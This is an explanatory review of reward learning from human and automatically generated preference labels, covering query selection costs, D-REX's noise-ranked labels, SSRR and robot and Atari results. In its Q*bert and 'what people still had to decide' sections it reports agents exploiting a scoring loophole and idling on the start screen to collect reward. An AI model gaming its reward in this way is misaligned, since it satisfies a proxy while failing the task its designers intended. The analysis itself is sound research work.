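The likely explanation is that an untrained agent misses most balls, so clips of its play often show the ball passing its own paddle and seldom show the agent scoring. The labels therefore train the reward model to penalize misses but give it very little information about winning a point. As the agent improves, it learns to return every ball, and the reward model does not penalize it for failing to score.

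Under the true reward, an endless rally earns nothing and a won point earns 1, but hardly any early clips would have let raters compare the two. If labelling continues during training, raters see long rallies beside won points and prefer the points. The reward model then gives the rally a lower reward, which gives the agent an incentive to attack.

The same thing can happen in any task where the policy changes, because training moves the agent away from the labelled clips and towards states with the highest predicted reward, including those where the prediction is too high. An error that would hardly matter in a random sample of behaviour can then dominate what the agent does.

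As a compromise, Christiano and colleagues normally collected some labels at the start and the rest during training. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the labels (175 of 700) were for an untrained agent's behavior, so that the first rewards were not meaningless. The labeling rate for the rest fell to half its initial value after 2 million time steps and to a quarter after 6 million. On Atari, only 500 of the 5,500 labels came at the start, and the reward model was trained on the latest 3,000 labels to keep old comparisons from outweighing new ones.

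People can't follow such a schedule exactly. The contractors booked slots in a spreadsheet, so their labels came in bursts. The researchers attribute irregular progress on Hopper to one contractor who didn't keep to the usual schedule.

Even a good selection rule can't make up for asking too early if it has to choose among recorded clips, because no clip from early in training shows skilled play. Query synthesis can partly avoid this problem, because a program with an accurate model of the robot's movements can compose a skilled trajectory before any agent has learned one. Sadigh and colleagues could therefore finish asking questions before they had a policy to train, at least for a reward with five weights.

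### What a question costs

A count of labels leaves out the time people spend waiting. In the physical-arm test where each question took about 45 seconds to generate, participants answered 15 questions, so they waited more than 11 minutes. In 45 seconds, Christiano and colleagues' contractors could have compared 9 to 15 random pairs. Watching a robot arm takes longer than watching a clip of one or two seconds, so fewer robot-arm comparisons would fit in that time, but the wait could still cancel out a large reduction in the number of questions.

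The participants in that test also used a system in which they gave the robot five demonstrations by keyboard. Many struggled with the controls. Even so, the participants did not rate the system with one demonstration and 15 questions as significantly easier to use. One person said it was hard to infer what the questions meant.

Searching a prepared list of pairs is quicker. Raters can also have to wait for reasons other than active selection. In their written instructions, Christiano and colleagues told contractors to wait a minute if the server ran out of clips.

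Hard pairs probably also take longer to answer. If a random pair takes four seconds and a selected one takes eight, halving the number of questions saves no time. An experiment with a synthetic oracle can't measure the extra time, because the oracle answers every pair instantly.

Whether choosing the questions is worthwhile also depends on how much each answer costs. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of computing to train the agent cost about $25. A rule that halved the number of labels would have saved $18, so it would have lost money if it added a day of computing. The researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further was already bringing diminishing returns.

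The calculation changes when each answer takes minutes. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) estimates how many answers a simulated human–robot system needed before its reward model predicted preferences with 10 per cent error. The study allows two minutes of experiment per query.

| Selection rule | Queries needed | Time at two minutes each | Saving over random |
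|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours | |
| Mutual information (another name for information gain) | 563 | 18.8 hours | 41% |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 13.8 hours | 57% |

Noisier answers increased the number of queries needed, but they also increased the advantage of active selection over random selection. This is encouraging, because simulations without noise might have exaggerated the benefit. However, the advantage of choosing queries by mutual information shrank as the number of dimensions grew, and at the highest number tested this method needed more queries than random selection. The program estimates information gain from a limited sample of possible rewards, which may represent a large space poorly.

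### Do the savings survive with real people?

Researchers now often take active selection for granted. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes information gain as standard and uses it for every baseline in its main simulations. This is a sensible way to test a new kind of feedback, but it means the main comparison no longer includes randomly chosen queries. A separate experiment compares the study's own active sampling with random sampling.

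One of the most detailed recent tests, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), concerns a robot that has already seen demonstrations. A person might teach a robot arm to carry coffee away from a laptop but pay too little attention to how close it comes to people. The usual method starts with whatever the demonstrations seem to imply, including the mistakes, and uses its early questions to correct them. The paper's method instead keeps the robot's beliefs about well-taught features, discards those about poorly taught ones and assumes that irrelevant objects hardly matter. Choosing questions by information gain then leads the robot to ask about what the demonstrations left unclear.

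They tested this on two simulated arm tasks, with a program answering the robot's questions. Across 20 set-ups, the corrected starting belief improved the learned behaviour over the usual active method by an average of 13 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. The robot also learned faster with the corrected belief than with random questioning. But when it wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded correct information and began with a worse reward.

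The researchers then asked 12 people to teach the coffee task under four conditions. The robot started with either the usual belief or the corrected one, and either told people which feature it was unsure about or gave no explanation. Each person answered 80 questions, ten for each of two versions of the task in each condition. Both changes significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than their separate effects would suggest.

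The explanation also made questions easier and reduced the workload people reported. The corrected belief helped the robot learn more from each question but did not change the workload (p = 0.985). People did not clearly prefer any of the four conditions. Some liked knowing what to look for, while others wanted to balance all the features themselves.

Explanations helped less in simulation. When the demonstrations left only one feature unclear, the learned behaviour improved at first and then got worse, because answers about that feature didn't show how to weigh it against the others. But the simulated person, unlike real people, paid full attention to every feature even without an explanation, so the simulation probably left out the main benefit of telling people where to look.

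Every condition in the user study chose questions by information gain, so the advantage over random questions has been shown only in simulation, as in Sadigh's work. The study also favoured the method, because Merker and colleagues gave the robot the correct list of poorly taught features, which it would normally have to infer, and told participants what the task required. Participants watched simulated motions because arbitrary ones would be unsafe on a physical arm. The researchers also applied the method to a real Franka arm carrying a knife through a kitchen, but they ran the reward learning beforehand in a simulated copy.

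Tung and colleagues, whose program redesigns the scene before asking a question, also tested their method with people. Participants preferred it to earlier methods and reported lower mental workload. This fits the result for explanations, which also make the relevant difference easier to see.

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to ask for more than a choice between two clips. According to *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026), richer kinds of feedback can speed up learning but are mentally harder to give. Answering fewer questions may therefore take just as much work.

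Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of answering questions with guiding an arm by hand, using ratings from a separate group of 12 people in an earlier study. Physical demand was much lower for questions (3.8 against 31.7). Excluding physical demand, the workload was 20.1 for questions and 22.7 for guiding the arm, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

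## How can a noisy copy of a demonstrator produce labels without a rater?

A program can produce preference labels on its own if it has a policy that does a task passably and a reliable way to make that policy worse. D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) does this by adding random actions to a cloned policy. Brown and colleagues tested it on nine simulated tasks, and in eight of them the resulting agent beat the best demonstration. People still made several choices that affected the labels, although nobody compared clips.

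### From demonstrations to a new policy

The method has five steps:

1. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to copy the demonstrator.
2. The program runs the clone at several noise levels. At each step it carries out the clone's choice with probability 1 − ε and picks an action at random with probability ε.
3. It pairs trajectories from different noise levels and labels the one with the lower ε as better.
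4. T-REX cuts clips from the paired trajectories and fits a reward model to the labels.
5. A new policy trains on the learned reward by reinforcement learning.

The robot tasks, Hopper and HalfCheetah (a running robot), used different settings from the seven Atari games. A rollout is one run of a policy.

| Setting | Robot tasks | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 1,000 recorded steps | 10 playthroughs |
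| Noise levels (ε) | 20, evenly spaced from 0 to 0.95 | 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 |
| Rollouts per level | 5 | 20 |
| Total rollouts | 100 | 100 |
| Labelled pairs of clips | Three sets of 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Clip length | Up to 50 steps | 50 to 200 frames |
| Training of the new policy | 1 million steps | 50 million frames |

For the robot tasks, D-REX trained three reward models, each on a separate set of 5,000 pairs, and the new policy learned from their average. According to the *D-REX Project Page*, the imitation method, the way of adding noise and the way of learning from preferences can each be replaced with an alternative.

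A clone rarely beats its demonstrator, so any improvement on the demonstrator has to come from the reward model. Suppose a robot runs more slowly each time the noise increases. The reward model learns to give faster running more reward, and it may continue to do so at speeds higher than any in the trajectories. Reinforcement learning can then find a policy that runs faster than the demonstrator. The reward model also penalises whatever becomes more common with noise, such as spilled water, and can ignore whatever is equally common at every noise level.

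Brown and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation before training any new policies. They used the reward models to predict returns for unseen trajectories from agents better than the demonstrator. On most tasks, the predicted returns correlated fairly strongly with the true ones.

### Why should more noise mean worse behaviour?

Let β be the probability that the clone picks the best action. The noisy clone picks it if the program leaves the clone's choice alone, which has probability 1 − ε, and that choice is the best one. If there are so many actions that a random one is almost never the best, the expected fraction of suboptimal actions is

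1 − β(1 − ε).

With few actions, a random choice is sometimes right, so the fraction of suboptimal actions is smaller. For n actions, it is (1 − β)(1 − ε) + ε(n − 1)/n. The table gives the expected number of suboptimal actions in 1,000 steps for a clone that is right 60 per cent of the time.

| Noise level (ε) | Very many actions | Six actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.25 | 550 | 508 |
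| 0.5 | 700 | 617 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 833 |

The second formula rises with ε only if β is greater than 1/n, so the clone must choose better than chance. If it only matches chance, noise has no effect and the labels are uninformative. If it does worse than chance, noise improves its choices and the labels are backwards.

Good demonstrations don't guarantee a good clone. In *SPLASH!* (Crowley, Serlin and colleagues, 2025), a person won 47 of 50 games of capture-the-flag with simulated boats. A clone that imitated how the boats were steered won only 2 of 100 games against the same opponent. A clone trained on the same games to choose among ready-made behaviours, such as "attack" and "guard", won 99. Adding noise would have worsened the first clone's play much less, because it already won almost no games.

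The estimate also assumes that each state has one best action, that the states are independent, and that the clone is equally likely to be right in all of them. The last assumption is doubtful for human demonstrators. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, note that demonstrators typically do well in specific contexts and may do poorly outside them. A clone is likely to inherit that pattern.

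Suboptimal actions also differ in how much return they lose, so their number does not measure the total loss. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, a wrong move does little harm while the ball is far from the paddle but can make the player miss the ball when it is close.

A clone's errors also compound, so Brown and colleagues adapt an earlier bound, under which the loss compared with the best policy is at most T²(1 − β(1 − ε)) over T steps. A policy that can lose at most 1 point per step can't lose more than 1,000 points in 1,000 steps, but for β = 0.6 the bound is 400,000 without noise and a million when every action is random. An increase in this upper limit also doesn't prove that the loss itself increases.

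The experiments are better evidence. Brown and colleagues measured the clones' true returns at each noise level, and the average return fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it matched a random policy's. But each average covered 5 rollouts on the robot tasks and 20 on Atari, whereas each label compares two individual clips.

The difference matters most when the noise levels are close. Two 50-step clips from the clone above, one without noise and one with ε = 0.05, should contain 20 and 21.5 suboptimal actions on average. Chance variation is much larger than that gap, so the clip with less noise would be worse nearly four times in ten (counting half of the ties). If the noisier clip had ε = 0.3 instead, the error rate would be about 3 per cent. For the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues therefore discarded pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. This left 105 of the 190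 possible pairs of levels and made reward learning more stable.

### When is the agent sure to beat the demonstrator?

Brown and colleagues prove that the new policy beats the average demonstration if

best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2e / (1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The term d measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from that of the best policy. It is the largest difference between the two policies' totals for any feature, where each total is summed over time and discounted by γ. The proof assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features and that the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1.

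Suppose every feature lies between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no policy's learned return can exceed 100. If the learned reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the error term is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2. If d is 3, the demonstrator must fall more than 5 points short of the best possible return. If the error can reach 0.1, the shortfall must exceed 23 points.

The ideal demonstrator for D-REX is neither very good nor very bad. A poor demonstrator makes the condition easier to meet because it leaves more room for improvement. But its clone is also closer to random, so its performance differs less between noise levels and the learned reward is likely to be less accurate.

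The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It assumes the largest possible reward error at every step, and an agent may do well despite larger errors if they occur in states that don't matter. Nobody can check the condition in a new task, since that would require the true reward. It also applies to any learned reward, regardless of how the labels were produced, so it doesn't establish whether noise-ranked labels make e small enough.

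### How much does a label narrow down the reward?

The paper's estimate that seven random labels remove 99 per cent of the ambiguity comes from a proof that k random labels reduce the set of wrong rewards by a factor of 2^k. The proof assumes that each label rules out half of the candidate rewards and that every wrong reward is equally easy to rule out, so each new label halves the number of wrong rewards left.

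A nearly correct reward is harder to rule out, though, because it agrees with the true reward on almost every pair. Suppose there are two features, and the boundaries that the labels draw through the weight space are equally likely to point in any direction. Each label then has a 50 per cent chance of ruling out weights at 90 degrees to the true ones, but only a 5 per cent chance of ruling out weights at 9 degrees. Averaged over all directions, k labels leave 1/(k + 1) of the possible rewards. Ten labels therefore leave one eleventh, and removing 99 per cent takes 99 labels, not the seven that would be enough if each label halved the set. With more features, the first few labels come closer to halving the set each time, but progress slows down in the same way.

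Noise-ranked labels are also far from random, because every trajectory in D-REX comes from noisy versions of one clone. In the proof, labels come from all possible pairs of trajectories and are always correct, whereas some D-REX labels are wrong. The five Atari noise levels form ten pairs, but if each level is better than the next noisier one, the four comparisons between neighbours already imply the other six. Rollouts at the same noise level can behave differently, which adds some variety, but as with T-REX, the 40,000 labels still contain far less information than 40,000 independent judgements would.

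Even a large reduction in volume can leave the weights imprecise. Halving the range of each of ten weights reduces the volume by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so ten ideal labels could eliminate 99.9 per cent of the candidates but only halve the range of each weight. The last layer of the Atari reward model combines 64 values, and 64 ideal labels might only halve the range of each of their weights.

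Correct labels can even produce a completely wrong reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, using a task with three actions, only the first of which earns a reward. In a version of their example, one demonstrator always takes the first action and another always takes the third. Two more take the second action 95 per cent of the time and the first action otherwise. Three correct labels rank each of the other three demonstrators above the one that always takes the third action.

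Suppose the rewards of the three actions can't be negative and must add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is then lowest when the second action gets all the reward, because two of the three labels favour demonstrators who mostly take that action. The total loss is 1.35, compared with 1.65 for the true reward. An agent trained on the learned reward would never take the only action that earns any true reward.

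The example works because no label compares the first action with the second. Kim and colleagues apply their result to D-REX because it uses the same loss. D-REX has a similar gap because none of its automatic labels compares the clone with anything deliberately made better. Kim and colleagues point out that the existing theory of ranked demonstrations guarantees better performance under certain conditions, but not that the method finds the true reward.

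### Results on nine tasks

The table compares D-REX with the demonstrations, the cloned policy and GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning). GAIL trains a policy to behave so much like the demonstrator that a second network can't distinguish the two. The survival column shows agents whose only reward was 1 point per time step.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | GAIL | Survival reward | D-REX |
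|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,029 | 1,168 | 944 | 2,700 | | 2,072 |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 188 | −116 | 85 | | 973 |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 0.3 | 68.9 | 94.7 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 62.4 | 0 | 247.9 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 | −9.5 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 554 | 1 | 801 |
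| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 426.5 | 364.8 | 624 | 1,122.5 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong, by 77 per cent on Hopper and 418 per cent on HalfCheetah. The HalfCheetah result is impressive because the clone was much worse than the demonstration it copied. GAIL beat D-REX on Hopper, where D-REX's returns varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,574.

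For Atari, Brown and colleagues report an average improvement, excluding Q\*bert, of 39 per cent over the best demonstration. That average counts Pong as a drop of 168 per cent, a figure that means little because Pong scores can be negative. Excluding Pong as well, the average is about 81 per cent, and Beam Rider accounts for more than half of it.

The agent's worst playthrough also scored higher than the demonstrator's worst in six of the seven games. The exception was Pong, where the agent's worst score was −21, the lowest possible.

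The choice of demonstrators favoured D-REX. The experiments used partly trained reinforcement-learning agents, chosen to perform much better than random but well below fully trained agents. Adding noise was therefore likely to worsen their performance, and there was plenty of room to improve on it. A person's demonstrations may not have either advantage, and a person may make different mistakes from a half-trained agent.

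As with T-REX, the researchers also reported the best of three training runs, judged by the true reward. Without a known reward, someone using D-REX would have to pick the best run by watching the policies.

### Did the agents only learn to stay alive?

In most Atari games, players who survive longer score more points. D-REX also converts its predicted Atari rewards to numbers between 0 and 1, so the agent earns some reward for every extra step, whatever happens in it. Brown and colleagues added the survival reward to test whether rewarding survival alone explained the results.

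A reward for survival explains some of D-REX's wins over the best demonstration. An agent that earned points only for staying alive also beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, three of the six games where D-REX did. D-REX still scored 29 to 38 per cent more than the survival agent in those three games. Part of that gap could be luck, because D-REX's scores come from the best of only three runs, and the survival agent had an identical set-up.

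Enduro and Seaquest provide much stronger evidence for D-REX. In both games, a player can keep the game going indefinitely by doing nothing, and the survival agents scored 0 and 1. D-REX scored 248 and 801, so its labels must have contained some information about how to play. In Seaquest, for example, the learned reward dropped sharply just before an enemy hit the player's submarine.

The paper has no survival comparison for the robot tasks. One would have been useful for Hopper, where a run ends when the robot falls over.

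### Q\*bert and Pong

The T-REX agent got its high Q\*bert score from what Brown and colleagues call a known loophole that allows nearly infinite points. *Back to Basics* (2018) describes how the player lures an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, losing a life each time but earning enough points for a new one. The paper also describes a bug that makes the platforms blink and the score climb towards a million. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), this bug raised the highest known score from around 24,000, and the game's original developers were unaware of it.

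D-REX's score of 22,544 points suggests that its agent used the first trick. A reward for survival would also encourage that trick, because each new life prolongs the game, and the agent trained on that reward scored 17,074. Brown and colleagues also had trouble interpreting which parts of the screen affected the learned Q\*bert reward. The high score is therefore poor evidence that the labels taught the agent to play the game as intended.

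In Pong, the policy trained on the learned reward did much worse than the clone used to produce the labels, scoring −9.5 against the clone's 8.6. The survival agent also did better than D-REX. Brown and colleagues don't explain the failure, but Crowley and colleagues identify a problem that may have contributed to it.

D-REX keeps T-REX's rule that the Atari clip labeled better must not start earlier than the one labeled worse. The rule makes sense when a player can only make progress, but against an opponent a player can also fall behind. Suppose the agent loses two games, and by more in the one with more noise. D-REX may then label the end of the less noisy game, when the agent is far behind, as better than the start of the noisier one, when the score is still tied.

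Crowley and colleagues tested D-REX on capture-the-flag. D-REX's reward fluctuated so much that it didn't clearly show which team was gaining. Their method, SPLASH, produced a reward that rose when the agent's team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did. SPLASH compares whole games instead of clips and discards noise-ranked labels that contradict the final score. But someone has to define the score and what counts as winning, which D-REX is meant to avoid.

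### What people still had to decide

The labels were automatic, but the researchers had to make several choices to get useful ones:

- They added four recordings of an Atari player doing nothing and ranked them below all the others. Without these, some agents stayed on the start screen and collected small rewards indefinitely. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this adds some knowledge of the task, and that doing nothing may be the best choice in very risky situations.
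- They set the lowest Atari noise level at 0.02 instead of 0, because a clone without any randomness often got stuck. In Breakout, for instance, it might never launch a new ball after losing one.
- They discarded robot pairs with similar noise levels and kept T-REX's rule about when Atari clips start.
- They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward model, along with other displays such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest and part of the dashboard in Enduro.

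Hiding the score made the test fairer, because a reward model given the score might have learned to reward a rising number. But someone had to know each game well enough to decide what to hide. The recordings of doing nothing are closer to human preference labels, because a person judged one kind of behaviour worse than all the rest. That judgement takes a few seconds per task and needs no comparison of clips, so D-REX still saves nearly all of the raters' work.

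### Noise as a judge of rewards and dances

*PROF* (2025) uses noise for a related purpose, to choose between candidate reward functions. It adds noise to expert demonstrations and picks the reward function that most often scores the originals above both the noisy versions and a set of other recordings. It leaves the last step of each demonstration unchanged, because noise there could turn a success into a failure, or the reverse, and make the label wrong.

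In *Explore 3D Dance Generation via Reward Model from Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2023), Wang, Zhuang and colleagues applied D-REX to a program that generates dances to music. They trained a clone of human dancers on motion recordings and ran it at the same five noise levels that Brown and colleagues used for Atari. The table shows how far the dances' movement statistics were from those of human dances, and the average total reward the reward model gave the generated dances.

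| Noise level (ε) | Distance from human dances | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13.9 | 206 |
| 0.25 | 40.5 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 48.6 | 52 |
| 0.75 | 53.8 | −20 |
| 1 | 57.2 | −92 |

The reward model identified the less noisy of two dances about 97 per cent of the time, even with new music. On new music, further training on its reward raised the variety of movement from 6.27 to 7.96 and slightly reduced the distance from human dances, from 28.6 to 26.3, while the match with the beat hardly changed. The dancer also began to perform the Thomas flair, a difficult street-dance move that was in the human recordings but that the clone had not performed.

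Wang and colleagues assume that people like noisier dances less, so they interpret the learned reward as reflecting human preferences. But their measurements were all automatic, so they don't show whether people preferred the new dances. The 97 per cent accuracy measures only how well the model detects noise.

The reward model seems to have learned the order of the noise levels better than the differences in quality between them. Nearly two thirds of the increase in distance from human dances came between the first two levels, but the reward fell by 71 to 79 points at every step. The labels record only which dance had less noise, so they can't show that the first drop in quality was the largest. A later method called SSRR is meant to overcome this limitation by estimating how performance falls as noise increases.

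## What can noise-ranked labels not tell a robot?

A noise-ranked label ranks behaviour close to the demonstrator's above behaviour closer to random. Even when that ranking is correct, it is a small part of what a person can express by comparing clips. The labels never deliberately compare two good ways of doing a task, and they count a mistake as good behaviour if the demonstrator always makes it. They also record only the order of the noise levels, not how much the noise harms performance, although a little noise ruins some tasks and hardly affects others.

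### Many labels, one comparison

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and let φ(clone) and φ(random) be the average features of trajectories from the cloned policy and from random actions. If the features change in proportion to the noise, trajectories at noise level ε have average features

φ(ε) = (1 − ε) φ(clone) + ε φ(random).

A label that ranks noise level ε₁ above a higher level ε₂ then means

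(ε₂ − ε₁) × w · (φ(clone) − φ(random)) > 0.

Because ε₂ − ε₁ is always positive, every label gives the same inequality. On average, 40,000 labels therefore rule out only what a single label does, the reward weights under which random actions beat the clone.

In practice, errors compound and rollouts vary by chance, so the labels also constrain the reward in some other directions, but nobody chooses those directions to settle a question about the task. Brown and colleagues also treat all trajectories from one noise level as equally good, so no label distinguishes a lucky rollout from an unlucky one at the same level.

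This calculation and the next examples, about competing behaviours, personal taste, consistent mistakes and inaction, are inferences from how D-REX makes its labels. Researchers have mostly measured how performance falls as noise increases.

### Two good deliveries

Suppose we score a robot arm that carries a cup for speed and smoothness, each from 0 to 1. The clone scores 0.6 on both and random actions score 0.1 on both, so the labels require only that the two weights add up to more than zero. A reward that weights speed five times as heavily as smoothness meets that condition, and so does one with the weights swapped. These two rewards rank a fast, jerky delivery (0.9 for speed, 0.5 for smoothness) and a slow, smooth one (0.5 and 0.9) in opposite orders, and more noise-ranked labels would not show which order is right. A linear reward model trained with the usual penalty on large weights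 would weight the two features equally, though the labels don't require it. One human comparison of the two deliveries would rule out one of the two unequal weightings.

A user's taste can enter the labels only through the demonstrations. If one person is happy for a delivery robot to pass within 30 centimetres and another wants a metre, a robot that learned from the manufacturer's demonstrations will have the same reward function in both homes. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2024) suggests a partial answer, which is to use the learned reward as one of several objectives. Its D-REX labels came from 1,000 variations on a single demonstrated pattern, with obstacles in random places and noise levels from 0 to 0.2. The labels capture a style of driving, and the balance between that style and other goals can come from another source.

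### Mistakes the demonstrator always makes

Suppose a demonstrator knocks the cup against the shelf in nine deliveries out of ten. With half its actions random, the arm seldom reaches the shelf, so it knocks the cup in only one attempt out of ten. Knocking is more common in the less noisy trajectories, which are ranked higher, so the reward model is likely to reward it. Occasional slips do less harm. Brown and colleagues note that a clone may slightly outperform a demonstrator whose mistakes are spread roughly at random.

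*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) includes a biased simulated demonstrator that always reaches towards a point a fixed fraction of the way to the goal. If the fraction is one half and the goal is 20 centimetres away, the gripper goes to the 10-centimetre mark. Added noise would scatter the gripper around that mark, so noise-ranked labels would favour the mark over the goal.

A demonstrator who is consistently too slow is less of a problem. If noise slows the movement further, the labels rank faster movement higher, and the new policy can become faster than the demonstrator. Noise-ranked labels can therefore correct a weakness that noise makes worse, but if noise makes a bad habit less frequent, they reinforce the habit.

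Pan and colleagues compare imitation methods partly by whether they can handle mistakes that follow a pattern. ILEED estimates each demonstrator's skill but can't handle such mistakes because it models poor behaviour as uniformly random actions. The comparison doesn't include D-REX, which uses the same kind of random action to create its bad examples.

### When the robot should stop

If a child reaches in front of the arm, the best action may be to stay still. A policy that picks at random among six actions, including "do nothing", would stay still for 20 steps in a row about once in 4 quadrillion attempts. The trajectories therefore almost never show the robot staying still that long unless the demonstrator waited too.

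Brown and colleagues filled this gap by adding recordings of inactivity by hand, but they ranked doing nothing below everything else. Crowley and colleagues did the same in capture-the-flag, ranking inactivity below completely random play. A reward model trained this way might well give a robot arm more reward for flailing beside the child than for stopping. Brown and colleagues left tasks where inaction is best to future work.

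### How much does each step of noise cost?

Even where noise puts trajectories in the right order, the labels don't record how far apart they are. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove what this does to D-REX with three trajectories of increasing noise. Call their predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. The part of the Bradley–Terry loss that depends on r₂ is

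ln(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)) + ln(1 + exp(r₃ − r₂)).

The slope of this part of the loss is zero when r₂ − r₁ = r₃ − r₂, which puts r₂ halfway between r₁ and r₃. If r₁ is 4 and r₃ is 0, the best value for r₂ is 2. Raising r₂ to 3 would increase this part of the loss from 0.25 to 0.36.

The result doesn't include the noise levels, so trajectories with 0, 50 and 100 per cent noise would get the same three returns as trajectories with 0, 1 and 100 per cent noise.

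The theorem treats each return as a number that training can set freely, but a reward network scores states. A trajectory with 1 per cent noise passes through nearly the same states as one without noise, so the network should predict similar returns for both, whatever values would minimise the loss. On robot tasks, D-REX also compares only trajectories whose noise levels differ by at least 30 percentage points, so no label would separate 0 from 1 per cent. The problem is more realistic with noise levels of 0, 50 and 100 per cent. It may also explain the evenly spaced rewards in the dance experiment.

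To measure the real relationship, Chen and colleagues fully trained agents on five Atari games and five MuJoCo tasks. They replaced a growing share of each agent's actions with random ones and recorded the true return over 20 trials. The results closely followed a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

return(ε) = c / (1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))) + y₀.

In this formula, x₀ is the noise level at the middle of the drop, k sets its steepness, c sets its height and y₀ sets the floor. Suppose c = 1,000, y₀ = 0, x₀ = 0.2 and k = −20. The return is 982 without noise, 500 at ε = 0.2 and about 2 at ε = 0.5. With noise levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, the midpoint rule would give 491 at ε = 0.5.

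The sigmoid had an average R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.812 for D-REX's assumption. Part of that advantage comes from the sigmoid's four adjustable parameters, which make it easy to fit the Atari curves' five noise levels. A close fit is better evidence for the MuJoCo curves, which had 20 levels. The policies tested were also fully trained, whereas D-REX adds noise to clones of mediocre demonstrators, whose curves may have a different shape.

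### Fitting the curve without the true reward

A robot that doesn't know the true reward can't measure this curve directly. Chen and colleagues' method, SSRR, starts with a rough estimate from AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning). AIRL trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations together with a reward function that tries to score the demonstrations above the policy's own behaviour. SSRR then takes these steps:

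1. It runs the AIRL policy at many noise levels and adds up the rough reward for each trajectory.
2. It fits a sigmoid to those totals.
3. It trains a new reward network to make the total for each trajectory match the sigmoid's value at that noise level, using the squared difference as the loss.
4. It trains a new policy on the new reward.

SSRR thus learns from estimated returns instead of preference labels. It can represent a steep drop in performance at one noise level and almost none at another, and the sigmoid smooths out some of the rough reward's errors. But a sigmoid can't fall and then rise again, so SSRR still assumes that performance changes in one direction as noise increases. If AIRL rewards a consistent mistake as part of the goal, the fitted curve will probably include that error too.

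Each clip gets a share of the trajectory's value in proportion to its length, so a 100-step clip from a 1,000-step trajectory gets a tenth of that value whether it shows the best part or the worst.

The rough reward is least reliable for behaviour that differs from the AIRL policy's. A variant called Noisy-AIRL therefore adds random actions to some trajectories during training, with noise levels up to 0.25, and reweights the loss to correct for them. The table shows each learned reward's correlation with the true reward, averaged over five runs.

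| Source of noisy trajectories | Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | D-REX | 0.845 | −0.023 | 0.621 |
| Cloned policy | SSRR | 0.883 | −0.050 | 0.649 |
| AIRL | D-REX | 0.895 | 0.797 | 0.335 |
| AIRL | SSRR | 0.917 | 0.813 | 0.615 |
| Noisy-AIRL | D-REX | 0.860 | 0.880 | 0.199 |
| Noisy-AIRL | SSRR | 0.941 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The first row is D-REX's own method, but the paper's introduction lists that method's correlations as 0.854, 0.797 and 0.621. The Hopper value there matches the one for D-REX with AIRL trajectories, and 0.854 is probably 0.845 with two digits swapped.

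On Hopper, better trajectories mattered much more than the sigmoid. Both methods worked well with Noisy-AIRL, but neither worked with the cloned policy. On Ant, the high correlation required both Noisy-AIRL and SSRR.

The failure with cloned trajectories on Hopper also casts some doubt on D-REX's earlier success there. Chen and colleagues switched off the rule that ends a run when the robot reaches an "unhealthy" state, such as a fall. With the rule on, the return depends almost entirely on how long the run lasts, so even a constant reward for every step would correlate almost perfectly with the true reward. D-REX's earlier Hopper agent may have benefited from this rule, although the demonstrations also differed between the studies.

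Policies trained on the learned rewards improved as well:

| Task | Demonstrations | Average demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

SSRR's policies scored 163 to 241 per cent above the average demonstration and 1.8 to 2.1 times as high as D-REX's. For both methods, the researchers trained policies on whichever of five reward functions correlated best with the true reward, so a typical run would score lower. The demonstrators were again partly trained agents.

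### A table-tennis stroke

Chen and colleagues also taught a real Sawyer robot arm to hit a topspin stroke. They guided the arm by hand through five mediocre strokes that were slow and barely cleared the net. They could not use uniformly random actions because they controlled the speed of each joint, so they added Gaussian noise to the speed commands. Performance was clearly worse at the highest of nine noise levels than at the lowest, which supports ranking strokes by noise level on this arm.

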